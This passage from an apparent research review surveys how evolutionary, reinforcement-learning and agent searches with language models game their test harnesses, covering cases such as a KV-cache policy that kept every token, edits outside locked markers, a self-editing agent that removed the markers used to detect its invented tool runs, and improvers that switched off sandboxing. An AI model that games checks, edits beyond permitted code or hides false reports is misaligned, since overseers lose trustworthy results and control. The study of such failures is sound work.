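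### Evolution, reinforcement learning and agents

| Study | Search method | Main unintended passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | Evolution | Reused results, memory exploit |
| Gallego | Evolution | Code tuned to the tested configurations |
| Baronio and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Leftover answers, copied PyTorch code |
| Li and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Hidden streams, delayed work, stored answers |
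| Lin and colleagues | Agents in rounds | Lower precision, altered timers, hidden streams |

NVIDIA's method is close to evolution. After each round, the next group of agents sees all the valid solutions so far and can build on any of them. Both methods carry good programs forward without changing the models, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the scores to change the model.

The same exploits appeared under all these methods, which suggests that they depend more on the harness than on the kind of search. A harness that accepts a leftover answer will accept it whether the program came from an evolving archive or a model in training. The studies are not fully independent, because the first, third and fourth in the table all used KernelBench, and their models had probably learned from much of the same public code. NVIDIA's agents also used hidden streams and stored outputs when tested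 in a separately built harness, which adds some independent support.

None of the studies shows which method finds exploits more often. The rates of 32.8%, 30% and 14.5% come from different tasks and count different things: final kernels, winning kernels that failed a held-out test, and all submissions. Li and colleagues ran an evolutionary search on KernelBench for comparison and got average speedups of 1.18x to 1.41x, depending on the model, but they don't report how many of its kernels used an exploit.

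## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

Some exploits in generated GPU kernels needed detailed knowledge of PyTorch and CUDA, but others were much simpler. In one search driven by a language model, programs earned almost perfect scores because a mutation had deleted five characters.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted to save memory when a language model reads a long prompt. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, and looks them up whenever it writes a new token. For a long prompt, this "KV cache" can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy shrinks the cache by discarding the keys and values of some tokens.

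A policy can be a short Python program, so the researchers evolved policies with OpenEvolve, using a Qwen 3.5 model to write the edits. They scored each policy on RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks such as finding a fact in a long text. The model using the cache had to do these tasks after the policy had discarded most of the cached tokens, so a good policy kept the ones the model would need.

### The missing slice

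Two of four runs, each 500 iterations long, ended with a selection function like this:

```python
def select_tokens_to_keep(ctx):
    scores = ...                        # one score per token
    k = ctx.cache_budget                # number of tokens to keep
    if k >= len(scores):
        return np.arange(len(scores))
    return np.argpartition(scores, -k)  # should end in [-k:]
```

The first line of the function scores each token by its importance. The second reads the budget, which is 491 tokens for a 4,096-token prompt if the policy may keep 12%. If the whole prompt fits within the budget, the `if` statement returns the position of every token.

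The last line makes the selection. NumPy's `argpartition` returns the positions of all the tokens, with the positions of the *k* highest-scoring tokens last. The slice `[-k:]` should then keep only those *k* positions.

Suppose five tokens have the scores 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the budget is two. Python counts from zero, so the two highest-scoring tokens are at positions 1 and 3. `argpartition` might return 2, 0, 4, 3, 1, and the slice keeps only the last two, 3 and 1. Without the slice, the function returns all five positions and the policy discards nothing.

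The test harness accepted this output because every position was valid and none appeared twice. The code that compressed the cache kept whatever positions it received, and the fitness function measured only how well the model then did its tasks. Neither checked the number of positions against the budget. During the search, a program that kept every token therefore competed with programs that had to discard 83% of them.

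On the full benchmark, with a budget of 12%, both programs scored 95.6. The model scored 95.7 with no compression, and five existing methods scored between 42.2 and 70.6. Poudel and colleagues found the programs' scores suspicious, checked which tokens had been kept, and found that both programs had kept all of them.

When the researchers restored the slice, one program scored 68.2, about as good as the five existing methods, and the other scored 27.0, worse than all of them. The exploit had hidden this difference because a rule for choosing tokens has no effect when the program keeps every token.

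The researchers then added a check that the number of positions equals the budget, and a program that fails it now counts as invalid instead of receiving a score. This check would be too strict for policies that keep tokens in blocks of 20, because rounding to whole blocks changes the total. Poudel and colleagues list three requirements for block policies: the positions must be valid, they must be unique, and there must be the same number for every prompt in a batch. A program that returned every position could meet all three, so a harness for block policies also needs an upper limit on the number of positions.

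### Rewriting code marked as locked

For later runs, the researchers tried to stop the model from changing the selection function, including its slice. They placed only the scoring expression between the comment markers that show which code the model may change.

The researchers wanted to know whether evolution could reach their own best method from a distant starting point. That method combines three measures of how much attention a token receives. They started three runs of 1,500 iterations, but two stalled. In the third, the best program at iteration 1,073 used the same three measures, though with different weights. With 17% of the tokens kept, it scored 90.7, about half a point below the researchers' method.

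At iteration 1,264, another program took the lead with a score of 95.6. Its selection function no longer contained the slice, although the function was outside the markers. This program came from a different line of descent, so it wasn't a damaged copy of the honest one. The search did not retain the honest program, but Poudel and colleagues report it as the result of the run and treat the later score as a measurement error.

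They traced the edit to two gaps in OpenEvolve. Its default prompt includes an instruction to improve the program but nothing about the markers, and the code that applies the model's edits does not check that they fall between the markers. The markers are only comments, so nothing prevented the model from editing outside them. Earlier in the same run, another edit outside the markers had cut a data structure from 22 fields to five.

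A length check would have rejected the program no matter where the edit was. The researchers attribute both exploits to an output check that the harness did not enforce, so the fix from the first case was apparently not active in this run.

### Whole files and scoped edits

A language model can change a program by replacing particular passages (a scoped edit) or by rewriting the whole file. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used OpenEvolve and two similar systems on ten problems in computer systems research. They observed that whole-file rewrites led to more frequent and subtler exploits than scoped edits did.

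One of their problems, Prism, was to place AI models on GPUs as cheaply as possible without exceeding the GPUs' memory. In a whole-file rewrite, the language model deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Any code that used the variable now caused an error, but the program caught the error and carried on. In simplified form, the result might look like this:

```python
try:
    if memory_used > GPU_MEMORY_LIMIT:
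        return False          # placement does not fit
except Exception:
    pass                      # the limit no longer exists
return True
```

When `GPU_MEMORY_LIMIT` does not exist, Python raises an error at the comparison. The `except` block ignores the error, and the function accepts a placement of any size.

In another problem, Cloudcast, programs had to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers. The model was supposed to change only the function that finds a path, but it rewrote the file and produced a program that cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data.

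Cheng and colleagues give no counts, so the size of the difference between the two kinds of edit is unknown. A whole-file rewrite can also drop a line by mistake, because the model has to reproduce even the lines it isn't changing. The Prism program is harder to explain as a mistake of this kind, because it needed both a missing limit and code that could run without it.

Cheng and colleagues say that scoped edits cannot change code outside the markers. The run by Poudel and colleagues shows that this is true only if the software enforces the markers. Scoped edits also do not help when changing the permitted code is enough for an exploit. For example, the first two programs with the missing slice needed only a tiny change to a function that the search was allowed to edit.

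A score can reward the wrong thing even when the harness stays intact, as in another case from Cheng and colleagues. Some language models divide their work among many subnetworks called experts, which run on different GPUs. The task was to spread the load evenly. A generated program gave zero weight to 97% of the experts, which made the remaining load easy to balance. The researchers then required every expert to have at least one copy.

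### Mathematical scores that are only approximate

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does not let the evolved program edit the evaluation function, but its users have still seen many exploits. In the mathematics study, Georgiev and colleagues called this a "cheating phenomenon". They blamed it partly on harnesses that checked only some of the points where a condition should hold, and partly on those that relied on answers from cheap language models.

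The first problem they tried concerned how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. Candidates could be scored by the smallest overlap over all shifts from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the function's total area:

score(*f*) = min<sub>0≤*t*≤1</sub> ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x* / (∫ |*f*(*x*)| d*x*)<sup>2</sup>

Mathematicians already knew a function that scores about 0.37, and had proved that none can score more than 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and calculated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score.

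The study does not describe these functions, but a simple example shows how numerical integration can fail. Suppose a harness estimates the area under a curve from 0 to 1 by averaging its height at 100 evenly spaced points. A function could have a spike of height 1 and width 0.0001 at each of those points, and be zero everywhere else. The harness would estimate an area of 1, while the true area is

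100 × 0.0001 = 0.01

The estimate is 100 times too large. A score calculated by dividing one integral by another becomes far too high if the harness overestimates the first or underestimates the second.

Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only bounded step functions, which are flat on intervals of a fixed width. Such functions cannot spike between the measured points. With the same restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the best known bounds on several related problems.

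On another problem, the score depended on the last point where a function changes from negative to positive, and the search tried to move this point as close to zero as possible. The researchers compared a fast version of the harness, which used floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits, to a slow version that used exact fractions.

A floating-point program rounds 1 − 10<sup>−17</sup> to 1. If a function dips very slightly below zero far from the origin, the fast harness may therefore miss the dip and report too good a score. Georgiev and colleagues call the fast version "leaky" but do not report a specific false result that it accepted. Exact arithmetic would remove this leak but leave less time for testing other candidates.

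A classical search over functions could also find these spikes, just as Feldt's search found controllers that exploited an overflow in the aircraft simulator. A language model may find them sooner because it can write an elaborate function in one step.

### A list with a false length

Outside mathematicians had similar trouble with AlphaEvolve. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 of them over three months and more than 2,300 experiments. One participant reported that the system had created a new kind of list and "updated the meaning of length".

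In Python, this takes only a few lines:

```python
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000

answer = LongList([2, 5, 9])
```

`answer` behaves like an ordinary list of three numbers, except that `len(answer)` returns 1,000. Suppose the task is to find the largest possible set of numbers with some property. A harness might loop through the list to check each number, then return the list's length as the score. The loop would check only three numbers, all valid, and the program would score 1,000.

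The participant's remark does not include the code or the score. But in earlier work with users inside Google, Bäuerle and colleagues had also seen AlphaEvolve fool the evaluation function by returning unexpected types of object. A program can do this without changing the harness if it returns an object for which an ordinary operation, such as taking its length, does not behave as the harness author assumed.

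Bäuerle and colleagues describe exploits as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but do not count them. The interface included a language-model critic that looked for common loopholes before a search began. The critic found some, but others appeared during the search. The researchers paraphrase one mathematician as saying of promising results that often, "when they thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

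A third Google DeepMind study reports the problem in tests of safeguards for the company's Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also used it to search for prompts that would get past such safeguards. In early runs of the prompt search, some prompts grew so long that they crashed the servers, and the harness counted the missing response as a success. The researchers changed the rule so that a missing response counted as a failure.

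This is the same mistake as in the PHP harness, which recorded a crash as a pass. Exploiting it requires no special knowledge, since making a prompt longer is easy.

In the search for probes, a design could score well by luck, because a probe's performance depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training. Kramár and colleagues believe that this explains a large early improvement in their search, which tested about 2,500 designs. They reduced the effect by training each design several times. Selection favors lucky scores just as it favors exploits in the code, and the best designs improved less on the final tests than in the search.

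Most of the researchers on these three studies work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve and have little reason to exaggerate its failures, so their reports are good evidence that exploits occur in ordinary use. The reports don't give counts, so we can't tell from them how often exploits occur.

### Packing 26 circles

Ishibashi and colleagues counted exploits. Their system, Vesper, replaces the single call to a language model with a coding agent, which can read files, run programs and correct its mistakes before it submits a candidate. Each agent works for up to an hour in its own copy of the project, which includes the evaluation code.

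The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best programs reached about 2.636, slightly above the best human result of 2.634.

After Vesper scores a candidate, a second agent reads the candidate's code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper does not use flagged candidates as parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper with and without the second agent, and with each of two OpenAI models. They also varied whether agents could search a database of earlier attempts. They ran each combination twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run.

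| Model writing the programs | Access to earlier attempts | Programs per run | Flagged per run | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 92 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 26 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 101 | 0 | 0% |

When the detector was off, GPT-5.2-Codex produced programs with recorded scores above 10<sup>10</sup>. A short calculation shows how impossible this is. The circles do not overlap and the square has an area of 1, so the sum of π*r*<sup>2</sup> over all the circles is at most 1. For 26 numbers, the square of their sum is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. The sum of the radii is therefore at most

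√(26 / π) ≈ 2.88

Ishibashi and colleagues removed every score above 3 before reporting the best result. That cutoff catches the enormous scores, but a program that falsely reported 2.7 would pass it.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The counts of zero for the smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, are weak evidence for this on their own, because the same model was the judge in every condition and may have missed exploits it did not understand, including its own. The researchers did not test the detector on programs already known to be exploits or legitimate solutions, and they do not describe any of the programs it flagged.

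The raw scores provide some evidence that does not depend on the judge. With the detector off, the smaller model's best recorded scores were 2.63598 and 2.63586, so neither condition produced an obviously impossible result. The smaller model wrote fewer programs, but a rate of 7.8% would still give about eight exploits among 101. The difference between the models is therefore probably real in this experiment, but the experiment compared only two models on one task, with two runs per condition.

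The rate doubled when GPT-5.2-Codex could read about earlier attempts, which is harder to interpret. Agents may have picked up ideas for exploits from the database, or the two pairs of runs may have differed by chance. Ishibashi and colleagues do not offer an explanation.

They also report that detection improved the larger model's results, but the best scores in their table do not show this. Without access to earlier attempts, the best score was 2.63599 whether the detector was on or off. With access, it was 2.63110 with the detector on and 2.63599 with it off. Detection kept false scores from being reported as the result, but it used part of the token budget, so the search produced fewer programs.

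Another comparison suggests that the agent's freedom mattered as well as the model. Ishibashi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenEvolve, where it proposed each change in a single reply and could not open files or run code. Each run produced about 1,500 programs without a detector, but the best recorded score was an ordinary 2.54142. The same model scored above 10<sup>10</sup> only when it worked as an agent. OpenEvolve and Vesper differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show which of the agent's abilities made the exploits possible.

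### Systems that rewrite themselves

Most program evolution improves a program that is separate from the code that runs the search. Some systems instead use a language model to improve the code that directs the model's own work, although the model itself stays the same.

*Self-Taught Optimizer* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that starts with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of other code and keeps the best. The system then applies the improver to itself. In one task, a generated solution returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the harness calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

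NumPy makes this kind of mistake easy. For example, if a program compares a row of 20 predictions with a row of 20 correct answers, it gets 20 results. If the predictions are in a column instead, NumPy compares every prediction with every answer and returns 400 results. Suppose half the predictions and half the answers are 1, and the rest are 0. Then 200 of the 400 comparisons match, and a harness that divides by 20 reports an accuracy of 1,000%, even if the predictions are no better than guessing.

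Some of the improvers also turned off a setting meant to run generated code in a sandbox. This did not necessarily raise their scores, so it is better evidence of weak sandboxing than of passing tests by an unintended route.

*Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. The agent sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, such as a set of unit tests, when it had not. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored new versions with a detector that relied on markers in the agent's records. One version removed the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. Without the markers, the detector found no invented results and gave that version a perfect score, even though the agent was still inventing them.

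This exploit resembles an early case in which an evolved program deleted the file of correct outputs. In both cases the harness counted missing evidence as success. But random mutation produced the earlier program, while the language model had a written description of the goal and of what it should leave alone.

### Accident or knowledge?

The missing slice could easily be an accident. The shorter line is valid Python, and a human programmer might also forget that `argpartition` returns every position. Three separate runs lost the same slice, but this does not show that the change was deliberate, because language models learn from human code and may repeat its common mistakes. Selection then favors the few mistakes that raise the score. A random mutation that could delete part of a line might have made the same change.

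A list with a false length is much less likely to arise by chance. The program needs a subclass of Python's built-in list with a method named `__len__`, which Python calls to find an object's length. GenProg could not have written this unless the parts were already in the program. The language model supplied the knowledge of Python, but the participant's account does not show whether the model had access to the evaluation code or information about how the score depended on the length.

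Models can use details of a test harness when they have them. In one of the AlphaEvolve tests by Georgiev and colleagues, the task was to stack blocks so that they stick out as far as possible over the edge of a table. The scoring function rejected stacks that came within a small tolerance of falling. The evolved program moved every block back by twice that tolerance, and the model's explanation referred to the scoring function by name. The solution was correct, and the small shift was a sensible way to meet the requirement. But the ability to read a scoring function would also help a model find a loophole in it.

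Gallego's GPU kernels come closest to a direct test. The fast paths written for the held-out configuration disappeared once the task descriptions no longer revealed it, so they depended on the information the model was given about the test. The leftover answers and altered timers in other kernel studies, including Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, are harder to classify without a record of what information the model had when it wrote each change.

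Knowing how to exploit a test also doesn't imply an intention to cheat. The prompt asks for a higher score, and a model may write a change that exploits the harness while explaining it as an ordinary optimisation. The source code alone doesn't show whether the model intended the exploit. A useful experiment, which none of these studies did, would run the same search with the evaluation code visible and with it hidden, and compare both with random edits of similar size.

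Poudel and colleagues recommend using a stronger model that reasons before it answers, because they expect it to respect limits that the software does not enforce. They did not test this, and in Vesper the stronger of the two models produced all of the flagged programs. The model in their long run had its reasoning turned off, and its prompt did not mention the limits, so adding them to the prompt would be an easier first step. That might not be enough, since the Darwin Gödel Machine removed its markers despite an explicit instruction not to.

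## Why does selection find loopholes?

The way the search works can explain why GenProg deleted features or returned an empty list, even though its mutations were random and not guided by knowledge of the tests. Wrong programs that pass the tests are often numerous and close to the starting program. Many edits don't change the test results, so they accumulate. When a program gets a false high score, selection fills the population with its descendants. Researchers have measured each of these effects, although mostly in different systems.

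### How common are wrong programs that pass?

The count of wrong absolute-value functions included many that no search would produce. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined 1,104 sets of candidate patches that two real repair systems could produce. A set typically contained at most one correct patch for a bug, while wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. Larger sets contained correct patches for more bugs, but they could lead a system to find fewer correct patches.

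*Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) describes a similar effect in LoopInvGen, a tool that searches for statements that stay true every time a loop runs. A checker either accepts the tool's proposal or returns a counterexample, which becomes a new test. In one problem, the tool found the same statement using either a small language of formulas or a larger one, but it needed 30 more rounds with the larger one. In each extra round, it proposed a formula that fitted every example so far but was wrong.

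A short calculation shows how the number of candidates and the number of tests trade off. Suppose a search can produce *N* wrong programs, each of which fails on a fraction *ε* of inputs. If the *n* tests are random inputs, the expected number of wrong programs that pass them all is

*N*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a million wrong programs each fail on 10% of inputs, about 5,150 will pass 50 tests, about 27 will pass 100, and probably none will pass 200. The number of tests needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) proves a bound for evolved formulas that contains a similar logarithm.

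Extra tests do not help against a program that overwrites the reference outputs, for which *ε* is effectively zero.

How easily a search can reach a loophole matters, as well as how many loopholes there are. A repair system that can edit 100 statements and copy from 1,000 has 100 possible deletions and 100,000 possible insertions. If it first chooses between deleting and inserting with equal probability, any particular deletion is 1,000 times as likely as any particular insertion. The search will probably try removing the faulty feature long before it tries the one insertion that repairs it. This fits the finding that nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches had the same effect as a deletion or an early exit.

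Searches that build small programs from scratch have done much better. In *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022), ordinary genetic programming solved 65 of 200 list-processing tasks, and 57 of those solutions (88%) also passed 100 held-out examples. In *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018), 79.9% of the programs that passed their tests also passed the held-out tests. Among runs that reached the smallest known program size, the figure was 100%.

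In those experiments, the shortest passing program was usually the right one. This was probably because passing any test required calculating an answer from the input, so an empty program failed. In bug repair, a large program with one feature deleted still passes the tests for all its other features. Short programs are a danger when a program can pass the tests by doing something simpler than the task.

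### Edits that the tests cannot detect

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues measured how often a random edit to a program leaves its test results unchanged. They deleted, copied or swapped statements or machine instructions in 22 programs with 23,151 tests, editing only code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the edits were neutral, meaning that the edited program still passed every test. Liou and colleagues summarise the result as 20% to 40%, which fits most of the programs, but individual programs ranged from 21.2% to 90.4%.

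More variants pass when the tests are weak. When a bubble sort only had to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of its variants passed. Even with strong tests that reached every statement, an average of 26.7% of variants passed across four small sorting programs.

Selection finds loopholes mainly because a task has many correct programs. Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand and found that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve printed different white space, ten changed internal variables in ways that did not matter, and six did redundant work.

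A neutral edit is therefore often harmless, but neutral edits that would fail on an untested input survive selection just as easily. Neutral edits also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues started from a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, made one neutral edit after another, and reached working variants 250 edits away. GEVO's fastest version of the DNA program ADEPT contained 1,394 edits, only 17 of which substantially affected its speed.

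Four of those 17 edits were linked. The first worked alone, the second and third broke the program unless the first was present, and the fourth needed the other three. GEVO found the second in round 47, the third in round 213 and the fourth in round 221. The result was a legitimate speedup, but a search could assemble a four-part exploit in the same way if every intermediate program passed the tests.

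Even an edit that puts a wrong value into a program may leave the output unchanged:

```python
def mark(points, bonus):
    return min(100, points + bonus)
```

With 98 points, the function returns 100 whether the bonus is the correct 5 or a mistaken 50, so a test with that score can't detect the error. A test with 40 points can.

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often internal errors changed the output of ten programs evolved to calculate Fibonacci numbers. Langdon replaced the calculated value at each point in each program with a random number and ran the 20 tests. The output stayed the same in 99.7% of the 9.7 million cases. Some errors disappeared when the program multiplied them by zero, and many others affected only an index that was invalid anyway, so the program used a default value. The share of errors that survived fell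 by a factor of 100 within 14 to 23 nested operations.

99.7% is probably too high for ordinary code, because Langdon let the programs grow for 1,000 rounds with no limit on their size. But even in the smallest program, with 771 operations and values, the tests missed the error at more than 92% of the points. According to Langdon, the effect makes programs robust but also hides faults from testers.

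### How one exploit takes over

Suppose one program in a population of 256 uses an exploit that outscores everything else. To build the next round, the system repeatedly picks two programs at random and copies the better one, a method called a two-way tournament. If the exploit's share of the population is *p*, both picks miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. Its expected share in the next round is therefore

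*p*′ = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

While *p* is small, the share almost doubles every round.

| Rounds of selection | Share using the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 11.8% |
| 7 | 39.4% |
| 8 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 98.2% |

After ten rounds, all but about five of the 256 programs use the exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an optimiser can cause this just by keeping the outputs with high scores, without representing the evaluator's weakness.

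The calculation ignores further mutation, which would break some of the copies, and assumes that the exploit always spreads at its average rate. There is a 13% chance that no tournament in the first round picks the exploit, in which case the population loses it. GEVO avoids such losses by carrying its best four programs forward unchanged. Dividing the population into separate islands would slow the exploit's spread. Tournaments also don't favor an exploit that only ties with programs that work as intended, as the special case for −4 tied with the correct function. It must score higher.

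*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit in a scheduling task. Programs had to schedule 100 transactions in each of three workloads so that they finished as early as possible. The harness checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. The highest-scoring program scheduled one transaction per workload, skipped the other 297, and scored nearly five times as high as the best complete schedule.

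*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that in the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that further search means little once a single inflated score dominates the choice of parents.

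### Drawing independent samples instead

The simplest alternative to evolution is to ask a language model for many programs, each from the task description alone, and keep the best. The share of exploits among these programs stays the same however many the model writes, because no program is used to produce later ones.

The winning program can be an exploit even when exploits are rare, because selection chooses from many samples. If each sample has a probability *q* of containing an exploit, the chance that at least one of *N* samples does is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At a rate of one exploit per 10,000 samples, ten rounds of 256 programs (2,560 samples) have a 23% chance of including one, and it wins if it has the highest score.

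Sampling makes recovery easier, though. If researchers reject the winner, the next-best sample is an independent program, whereas most of an evolved population may descend from the exploit. Evolution can also reach an exploit in stages. A program that drops a few transactions scores slightly better than one that keeps them all, and its descendants can drop more.

The scheduling results fit this account. One search method's best program dropped about 45 transactions, and a second method's dropped 297. The best of 8,000 independent samples scored only about a fifth as much as the program that dropped 297. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, the second method's advantage over sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. However, when they repeated the searches with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, they found no incomplete schedules among the winners, so the exploit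 also depended on the model.

Sampling often does nearly as well as evolution on scores earned without loopholes. One step of evolution used about six times as many tokens as one sample, because its prompt included earlier programs. When Oved and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens, evolution with GPT-5 mini won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, but with Gemini evolution's average lead was 30%.

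In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A method that showed the model randomly chosen working programs from the previous round, regardless of score, matched or beat it on six.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a clearer benefit from evolution in programs that manage mobile networks. Over 64 proposals, evolution kept finding better programs, while prompting alone soon stopped improving. However, the comparison measured the budget in proposals rather than tokens, which can favor evolution.

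### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens and mentions evolution as one kind of selection that can cause it.

The regressional variant comes from noise. If a measured score is the true value plus a random error, choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. When true values and errors follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. Gideoni and colleagues saw this in searches for programs that solve competition mathematics by combining several calls to a language model. The scores were noisy, and the winning programs did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote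 among the model's answers.

In the extremal variant, the score tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Feldt's aircraft simulator worked for ordinary forces but failed for enormous ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that this variant is harder to anticipate than noise because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

The causal variant of Goodhart's law includes direct manipulation of the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. Similarly, a program that deletes the reference outputs or replaces the timer can improve its score without getting better at the task. The match is imperfect because in their account the person who relies on the measure changes it, while in program evolution the candidate program does.

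The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. Random mutation has no goals, so this variant does not describe GenProg or GEVO. It might describe a language model that deliberately exploits a test harness.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is huge. A high score remains useful evidence if huge gaps are very rare, but if they are common enough, pushing the score higher can become useless or even harmful. Bugs in a harness can produce huge gaps, as with the circle-packing scores above 10<sup>10</sup> in Vesper.

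### When is a score hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition. It compares a true score with a proxy, the score that the optimiser actually uses. The pair is hackable if the set of candidates contains some *a* and *b* for which

true(*a*) > true(*b*) and proxy(*a*) < proxy(*b*)

For example, let *a* be a program that sorts most lists correctly and *b* one that always returns an empty list. A user would prefer *a*, but a test that only checks whether the output is in order gives *b* the higher score, which makes the test a hackable proxy.

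A proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. A higher proxy score then means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, which offsets the point lost if the kitchen is left dirty, so the true score cannot fall. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true score, so the proxy is hackable.

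The proxy becomes hackable if the robot may also act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true score of 1.9. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. The paper's main theorem is that, when all such random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true score does, or if one of the two scores is the same for every policy.

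The definition carries over to program evolution, since it needs only a set of candidates and two scores. The theorem doesn't carry over, because it applies to policies that can vary continuously and to rewards that add up over the agent's actions. Programs are discrete, and a running time or the size of a mathematical construction need not be a sum of that kind. For any finite set of programs that differ in true score, a proxy that gives one point to the best programs and zero to the rest is unhackable, but writing it requires knowing which programs are best.

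Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability also does not predict whether a search will find the bad candidate. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, as optimising the proxy in a way that makes the true score worse than the base policy's. In program evolution, the natural base is the starting program. GenProg's empty list would then be reward hacking, because the original program sometimes sorted correctly. The definition would exclude a kernel that has a misleading measured speedup but runs no faster than the original on new inputs.

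### Does more search make it worse?

If each iteration has a 0.1% chance of producing an exploit, a run of 200 iterations has an 18% chance of finding at least one, and a run of 1,500 has a 78% chance. If the harness has no exploit that the search can reach, both chances are zero.

The scheduling exploit appeared in two of the 40 runs of one search method. A researcher who picked one of the 40 runs at random would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, or about 15% with three runs. Most studies use one to three runs, and Oved and colleagues see exposing such flaws as an advantage of larger experiments.

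Exploits may also matter more late in a search, when honest improvements are harder to find. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), honest programs for the Cloudcast data-routing task scored at most about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015. One exploit searched the functions that had called it, found the evaluation code and used it to compare plans before choosing one. In the longest search by Poudel and colleagues, the exploit overtook the honest program so late that stopping a little earlier would have returned the honest one. However, this is a single run.

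*SpecBench* (2026) tracked reward hacking by coding agents at each step of a search. More search did not reliably reduce reward hacking, and the most severe cases often got worse.

In searches for small programs, extra search instead made the resulting programs more likely to be correct. In *Stepping Stones*, 84.3% of the final programs were correct on held-out tests, compared with 79.9% of all the programs that passed during the search, because the search kept simplifying programs after they passed. In *Iterative Genetic Improvement*, the best new method solved 141 tasks, while ordinary genetic programming solved 65. The new method's solutions also passed the held-out examples more often (94% against 88%). The extra search helped because it was used to simplify programs or solve harder tasks, and the tests were good enough to reward that.

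### Long searches against a sound checker

The audit by Oved and colleagues lets us compare weak and strong harnesses. They ran 120 searches of 200 iterations on each of five tasks and checked whether the best program from each search had done the task.

| Task | What the harness wrongly accepted | Searches won by such a program |
|---|---|---|
| Serving AI models (Prism) | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
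| Transaction scheduling | Scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Data routing (Cloudcast) | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Data routing (Cloudcast) | Reporting a false price | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |

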